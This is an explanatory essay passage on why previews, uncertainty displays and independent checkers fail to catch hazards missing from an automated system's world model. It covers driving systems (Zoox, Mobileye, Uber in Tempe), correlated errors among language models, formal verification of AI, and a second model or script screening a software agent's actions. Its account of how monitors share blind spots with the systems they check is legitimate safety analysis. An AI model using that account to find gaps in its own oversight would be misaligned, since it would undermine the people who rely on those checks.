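Earlier studies disagree on whether showing uncertainty raises trust. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath's *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* found that an uncertainty symbol raised drivers' trust and gave them more time before a collision when the automation failed. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) notes in its review that when Helldin and colleagues showed uncertainty as a row of bars, drivers trusted the car less but took control sooner. Drivers in both studies responded better to failures,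 so an overall rise or fall in trust is a poor measure of such a display. It matters more whether trust falls at the right moments, as it did in fog in Kunze's study.

The largest of these studies had less encouraging results for displays alone. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) had 215 people watch short documentaries on a head-up display during a simulated automated drive of about 14 minutes. Some saw coloured bars beside the video that grew and turned red as uncertainty rose. For others, the message "check environment" replaced the video when uncertainty was high.

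| Group | Average time looking at the video |
|---|---|
| Video only | 473 seconds |
| Bars | 512 seconds |
| Interruptions | 376 seconds |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 seconds |

The difference between the bars and the plain video was not statistically significant. But in the eye-tracking recordings, the group with only the bars appeared to react late to a hazard near the end of the drive. Both groups with interruptions looked at the video less even while it was playing, and they rated the system as no harder to use.

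This suggests that a mark beside the blue line may not help a busy receptionist much. The tablet could instead withhold the "go" button until she opens the camera picture of the doubtful patch.

### Errors that raise no doubt

An estimate of doubt has to come from something the software receives or has learned. Call the estimate $q$. If the software computes it from the world model, then

$$q = k(m), \qquad v = h(m, \pi, q)$$

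and the preview still depends on the world only through $m$, so the office with the step and the office without it get the same doubt marks. If the software computes $q$ from the camera image instead, the marks can differ between the offices, but only if the edge of the step looks unusual enough to pass the threshold.

The table applies the four kinds of mark to hazards in the office.

| Hazard | Grey for unmeasured floor | Low confidence score | Disagreement between models | Unfamiliar-input detector |
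|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague kneeling behind the photocopier | Marked | No, because there is no detection to score | Probably not | No, because the view looks ordinary |
| Colleague on the floor, labelled "desk" | No | Only if "desk" scores low | Only if some models label her a person | Only if the training images rarely show people on the floor |
| Step by the windows | No, because the lidar passes over it | No | No, because every model receives the same map | Only if the edge looks unusual on camera |
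| Fire door about to close | No | No | Not if every model expects doors to stay open | No, because an open door looks ordinary |

A model can give a wrong label a high score when the right category is missing from its list. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) notes that a detector's fixed list of classes may not include a dead animal on the road or an object flying towards the car. Many classifiers divide 100% among the classes on their list, so all of it goes to familiar labels even when the object is unfamiliar, and one label may get most of it. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) cites evidence that software for labelling every part of a road scene produces spurious labels where there are unfamiliar objects.

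### Too many marks

A designer can lower the threshold so that fewer hazards go unmarked, but this also produces more false marks. Suppose a detector marks 80% of the hazards that the road model misses and wrongly marks 1% of safe stretches. In clear air, it would make 40 correct marks and 9,990 false ones over a million stretches, so only one mark in 251 would be correct. For one in ten to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04%.

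If the detector had the same rates in fog, about one mark in 22 would be correct. But fog itself may look unfamiliar to the detector, which could then mark nearly every stretch. The reviewer would learn from the marks that the car is in fog, but not which stretches are dangerous.

Zimmermann and colleagues try to reduce alarm fatigue, the habit of ignoring frequent false alarms, by flagging only images in which a person may be missing, not everything unusual. People may also trust unmarked areas too much, as they did unmarked films in the mammogram study.

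Drawing only the marks that affect the plan would help. If the software wrongly marks 5% of the office's 24,000 cells, the floor plan has 1,200 false marks, but only about ten of them fall on the 200 cells that the window route crosses. Showing only the marks on the route would leave out a doubtful object beside it that might move into the way, so the designer would need to include a margin around the route. The robot could also slow down and look again at weak marks, which takes a few seconds, and ask the receptionist only about those that remain.

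## Checking the plan against a second, independent model

An engineer who doubts the window route might use the delivery robot's software to simulate the plan a thousand times, with small random changes to the robot's speed and starting position. The simulated robot will arrive safely every time, because the simulation uses the robot's own map, which doesn't show the step.

The planner chose this route because it does well on the map, so doing well on the map again proves very little. The replay result, like the preview, depends only on the model $m$ and the plan $\pi$. It is therefore the same whether the office has a step or a flat floor, and a thousand successful replays give no more information about the floor than one.

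A check that uses the same model can still catch other mistakes, such as a bug in the planner or a turn too tight for the wheels. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) added a rule-based layer to a driving planner trained on 300 hours of human driving. The layer tested the planner's decisions for basic safety and cut collisions by 95% compared with the planner alone. But a layer like this can't react to a pedestrian missing from the system's model of the scene unless it detects pedestrians independently.

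### A checker with its own perception

An independent model is a second description of the same surroundings, built with different sensors, methods or data. A checker is a system, usually simpler than the planner, that tests the plan against such a model and can veto it:

$$m' = f'(\sigma'(s)), \qquad c = k(m', \pi)$$

Here $\sigma'$ and $f'$ are the checker's sensors and perception software, $m'$ is its model, and $c$ is its verdict, either "run" or "stop". Since $m'$ does not come from $m$, the two offices can reach different verdicts.

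For the step, the checker could be a small infrared sensor that measures the distance to the floor 30 centimetres ahead of the front wheels. Some robot vacuum cleaners have something similar. If the floor suddenly drops by more than three centimetres, the checker stops the motors. At half a metre a second, with a tenth of a second to react and braking at one metre per second squared, the robot needs 17.5 centimetres to stop, so it halts 12.5 centimetres before the edge.

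This checker has no information about desks, parcels or people and could not plan a route, but its simplicity makes it easy for an engineer to test on every kind of floor in the building. It does not change the preview, so the tablet still shows a clear route, the receptionist presses "go", and the robot stops at the step. A depth camera on the ceiling could measure the whole floor in advance, so the tablet could show the blue line ending at the edge before she approves the route.

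With the raw camera feed, the receptionist had to compare two pictures herself. A checker does the comparison in software and does not get tired, but it finds only the kinds of conflict its designers had it test for.

### Zoox's collision checker

The robotaxi company Zoox has published its safety case, the argument that its vehicles are safe enough for public roads. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), reposted by CleanTechnica, describes a main system that perceives the road, predicts what others will do and plans a path. A separate collision check uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether the path is safe or whether to intervene. The Next Web (2026) describes this check as a veto and one of the more unusual parts of the design.

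A Zoox patent application gives more detail, though it describes a design that the current cars may not use. In *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022), the main system sends the checker two planned paths, a main one and a backup that usually brings the car to a gentle stop. The checker tests whether each path is recent and starts from the car's real position, and whether the car can physically follow it. It also detects and tracks nearby objects itself, and tests whether the car would hit any of them.

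| What the checker finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The main path is clear | Follows the main path |
| The main path leads to a collision, but not soon | Follows the main path for now and warns the main system |
| The main path leads to an imminent collision, and the backup is clear | Follows the backup |
| Both paths lead to a collision | Makes its own path, for example by braking harder along the backup |
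| No path avoids a collision | Brakes as hard as possible, and may tighten the seat belts |

The application suggests using different methods for the two systems. The main system can use neural networks trained on up to hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. The checker can instead use a Kalman filter, a standard formula that combines each new measurement with the position expected from earlier ones, and predict that an object will continue in a straight line. These methods are cruder but easier for engineers to verify. Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, mentions both "geometric, interpretable algorithms" and deep learning, so Zoox's current checker does use some learned software.

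In Tempe, Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time her label changed. A cruder checker that tracked positions without using labels might have worked better, because it would have kept those positions, and a straight line through a few of them led into the car's lane. Volvo's braking system, which Uber had switched off, detected the collision course in Volvo's later simulations.

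The application leaves open how independent the checker is. The checker may use a subset of the main system's sensors, such as its lidar and radar. In some versions it also receives the main system's list of tracked objects, or runs the same learned model. Each of these overlaps makes the two systems more likely to miss the same thing.

The safety case does not report how often the checker intervenes or how many hazards it catches that the main system missed. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the safety case reflects Zoox's own method and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

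### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, has described one system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own world model, and the company has tested each in a separate fleet of cars. In the finished car, the camera system is the primary one and the other serves as a backup.

According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, validating a system that merges all its sensor data first would take hundreds of millions of hours of driving data, while validating each of two separate systems would take only tens of thousands. The reasoning is that the failure rates multiply if the failures are unrelated. If each system fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

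Using two systems also requires a rule for resolving their disagreements. In the slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, recommend a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to brake for the vehicle ahead. A vote doesn't work for questions such as where the lane runs, because three systems can give three different answers. For these questions, they propose a primary system that gives an answer, a guardian that judges whether it is valid, and a fallback that supplies another answer if the guardian rejects the first.

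Suppose each of the three fails with a small probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The car acts on a wrong answer in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

Adding the probabilities gives $3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$, the error rate of a majority vote among three systems. If each system fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million. The result appears in the slides as a theorem that holds if the failures are independent.

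NVIDIA sells another arrangement, in which rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, act as guardrails for end-to-end AI driving models. The company said in its 2026 announcement that these functions behave "within defined bounds", but did not explain which system controls the car when the functions and the AI model disagree.

### The chance that both models miss

All of these designs depend on the second model catching what the first one misses. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of hazards that the two models miss, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same hazard is

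$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each model misses 5% of hazards and the misses are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), both miss 0.25% of hazards. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the correlation adds 0.3 × 0.0475, and both miss about 1.7%.

| Correlation | Both miss | Chance that the second model also misses a hazard the first has missed | Hazards missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
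| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 33.5% | 17 |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 50 |

A second model is still worth having at a correlation of 0.3, since it catches two thirds of the hazards the first one misses. But a designer who assumed the models were independent would expect it to reduce misses by a factor of 20 instead of three.

Weather alone can make two models' misses correlated. Suppose a road is clear half the time and foggy the other half, and two camera-based models each miss 5% of hazards in clear air and 60% in fog. Suppose also that their misses are independent within each kind of weather. They jointly miss 0.25% of hazards in clear air and 36% in fog, or about 18% overall. Each model misses 32.5% on average, so if their misses were independent overall, they would jointly miss only 10.6%. The resulting correlation is 0.34, but engineers who tested both models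 only in clear air would have measured a correlation of zero.

Fog here leads to a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes two supposedly separate systems fail together. The Royal Majesty had the same kind of failure, because the autopilot's check and the position it was checking both depended on the compass and speed log. The most direct remedy is a sensor that fog doesn't affect. If the second model used radar and missed 5% of hazards in any weather, the two would jointly miss 3% in fog instead of 36%.

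Correlation between failures matters more when the systems are very reliable. For two systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the joint failure rate from once in 100 million hours to about once in a million. Mobileye's reduction in test data depends on ruling out such a correlation. Testing the systems in separate fleets can't do this, because they never meet the same hazard at the same moment. Measuring such rare joint failures directly would take millions of hours with both systems running.

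*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye's paper on its safety rules, allows for some dependence between systems. It gives the chance that a majority vote among three systems misses a hazard as at most $3cp^2$, where $p$ is each system's miss rate and $c$ is how many times more often two systems fail together than independence would predict. With 5% miss rates and a correlation of 0.3, $c$ is 6.7. With one failure in 10,000 hours and a correlation of 0.01, it is about 100. The formula holds in both cases, but using it requires measuring $c$.

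Simulations of automated cars show the same weakness. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several ways of combining driving systems and gave them faults such as wrong predictions. When both systems' world models had the same fault, collisions increased in all three two-system designs. A design with a third system coped better, even though that system was more limited than the other two.

### Separate programs that fail on the same inputs

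The obvious way to make two systems independent is to have different people build them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether this works in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million test inputs.

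Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, about ten times as many inputs as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with great confidence.

Some inputs were harder than others, and several programmers made equivalent mistakes on the harder ones. Supporters of the method objected that the programmers were students, not professional developers. A second program can still help, since on most inputs where any program failed, only one did. But the experiment shows that people who work separately can make related mistakes, because they may all find the same part of a problem confusing.

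AI models have more in common than programmers do, since many companies train them on overlapping data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

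Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. Choosing a checker from a different company only partly solves this, because Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors even after accounting for company and architecture. Someone who picks the two best models on the market may therefore get a pair with unusually similar blind spots.

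These agreement rates do not fit directly into the joint-miss formula, which requires the rate at which two models fail on the same item. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been unrelated, the expected number of such questions would have been practically zero. Some of the 160 may have a mistake in the answer key, and the models did not always choose the same wrong answer. Even so, a designer could not have found a reliable checker for those questions among the 37.

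Taking a majority vote among more models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about the country's legal system. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a rule that stopped whenever any model disagreed would have accepted a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of them. It would also have stopped very often, because some disagreement is common among 15 models.

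This evidence comes from exam questions, which are very unlike hazards on a road or in an office. Vision models may behave differently. Zimmermann and colleagues built a monitor around a second vision model, and it helped an object detector, though much less in rain, snow and fog than in everyday photographs.

### False vetoes and control of the brakes

A checker adds its own false alarms. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, a car that brakes whenever any one of three sensors triggers it will brake unnecessarily three times as often. A majority vote makes unnecessary braking rare, because two sensors would have to raise the same false alarm. But two sensors with the same fault can also outvote one that is right. In fog, the camera and the lidar may both report an empty lane while the radar detects a stopped lorry.

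Hard braking can be dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. *The Safety Shell* tested a checker based on Mobileye's rules, which limits how the car may move when it gets too close to something. The checker had to brake at 8 metres per second squared, harder than the 7 that Uber treated as an emergency. In the tests where an object stayed in front of the car, the checker also kept the car from continuing its journey. A design with three driving systems needed braking that hard in only one test, and only at speeds above 10 metres per second.

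Zoox's application describes a way to reduce these drawbacks by matching the response to the urgency. A distant collision triggers only a warning to the main system, which has time to change its path, while an imminent one usually leads to a gentle stop. Stopping is a good default for a delivery robot or a taxi on a city street. But a stopped car on a motorway is a hazard, and an aircraft can't stop in flight, so in those settings the checker needs a safe alternative plan as well as a veto.

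The designers must also decide which system controls the brakes. Volvo's system was off in Tempe partly because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two conflicting commands. In the Zoox design, the checker is between the main system and the controls, so its decision takes priority. Once it has taken over, it can keep control until a remote operator releases it, so the car doesn't switch back and forth between plans.

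When the checker stops the car for an object that the main system missed, a remote operator reviews the decision, and the preview can mislead the operator too. If the operator's screen draws only the main system's model, it shows a car standing still on an empty road, and the natural response is to let it go. The screen should therefore show the object the checker detected, labelled as the checker's, next to the main system's version and preferably with camera video. The disagreement is more useful to the operator than either picture alone, because it shows where one of the models must be wrong.

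### Proving a plan safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes much stronger checks for powerful general AI. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification. A person could check the proof without trusting the AI that wrote the plan.

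The proof holds relative to the world model, as the paper itself states. Suppose a verifier proves that the window route has no chance of ending in a fall according to the robot's map. The proof is correct, and the robot still falls. More generally, if $M$ is the model and $W$ the real world,

$$P_W(\text{harm}) \le P_M(\text{harm}) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event under this plan. A verifier can reduce the first term on the right to almost nothing. It can't bound $\delta$ from inside the model, and for the step by the windows $\delta$ is 1.

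Andrew Dickson similarly argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns a model of the world, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough to get strong guarantees about it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the proof depends on the world model and offer two main answers. One is to write the model in a form experts can read and audit, instead of leaving it inside a neural network. The other is to have the model represent its own uncertainty, so that the proof covers every possibility the model allows.

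Both answers help with some gaps. An expert who audits the robot's map can notice that it has no field for floor height, an omission that would be hard to find in a learned model's parameters. If the map had that field and marked it "unmeasured" along the windows, the verifier could not prove the route safe, and the robot would have to look first. But the auditor has to think of floor height, and the model has to represent the uncertainty. The proof has the same gap as the preview when nobody has thought of the relevant fact.

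Covering every possibility can also be impractical. Mobileye's 2017 paper considers road users the car cannot see, such as a child behind a parked car or traffic behind a building. It finds that a car would drive much too defensively if it assumed that every hidden spot contained a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, so it adds assumptions about hidden road users. The guarantee then depends on those assumptions too.

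That paper also shows the limits of a proof. It sets out rules for keeping a safe distance and proves that they prevent certain collisions, but the proof doesn't cover perception. The paper relies on several separate sensing systems to make misses rare, so the evidence for the car's model of its surroundings is statistical. A guarantee for a more general AI would probably also need to combine a proof about its rules with statistical evidence about its model, using a second model to test the first.

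The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on this idea that Dalrymple designed. Commercial products remain much narrower, applying fixed rules to a well-defined task such as driving, where engineers can list most of the objects that matter. Nobody has such a list for an AI that can send emails, hire people and write software.

### Screening what software agents do

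Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, can make plans that go wrong in much the same way. Suppose a company asks one to free up space on a server. The agent finds a folder called "old_backups", predicts that deleting it will free 200 gigabytes and change nothing else, and asks for approval. But the payroll program reads a file in that folder every Friday.

The company could have a second language model predict the result of each action before the agent takes it. Yangjun Ruan, Honghua Dong and colleagues (2023) built something close to this for testing, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. One language model imitated the software tools an agent was using, and another judged whether the agent's actions would have caused harm. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures this setup found were realistic. Running the same setup before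 each real action would turn it into a checker.

The 68.8% measures false alarms, not missed dangers. An imitation server contains only the files and programs that the language model makes up, so the payroll program would appear in it only by luck. If the second model reads the same folder name as the agent, it will probably also assume that old backups are safe to delete. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used language models to grade other models. The graders overrated less accurate models because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they would have given the same answers themselves.

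A simple script may be a better checker here. It could list the programs that have opened files in the folder over the past month, which would include the payroll program. The script can't make predictions and has no representation of payroll, but it uses the server's records instead of the folder's name. If a program has used the folder recently, the script can block the deletion and show the reviewer the program's name beside the agent's prediction that nothing else will change.

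False vetoes do less harm with an agent like this than with a car, because a deletion can usually wait an hour while someone makes a phone call. The company can also have the agent move the folder to a holding area for a month before deleting it. A month would be too short, though, if the script missed a program that reads the folder only once a quarter.
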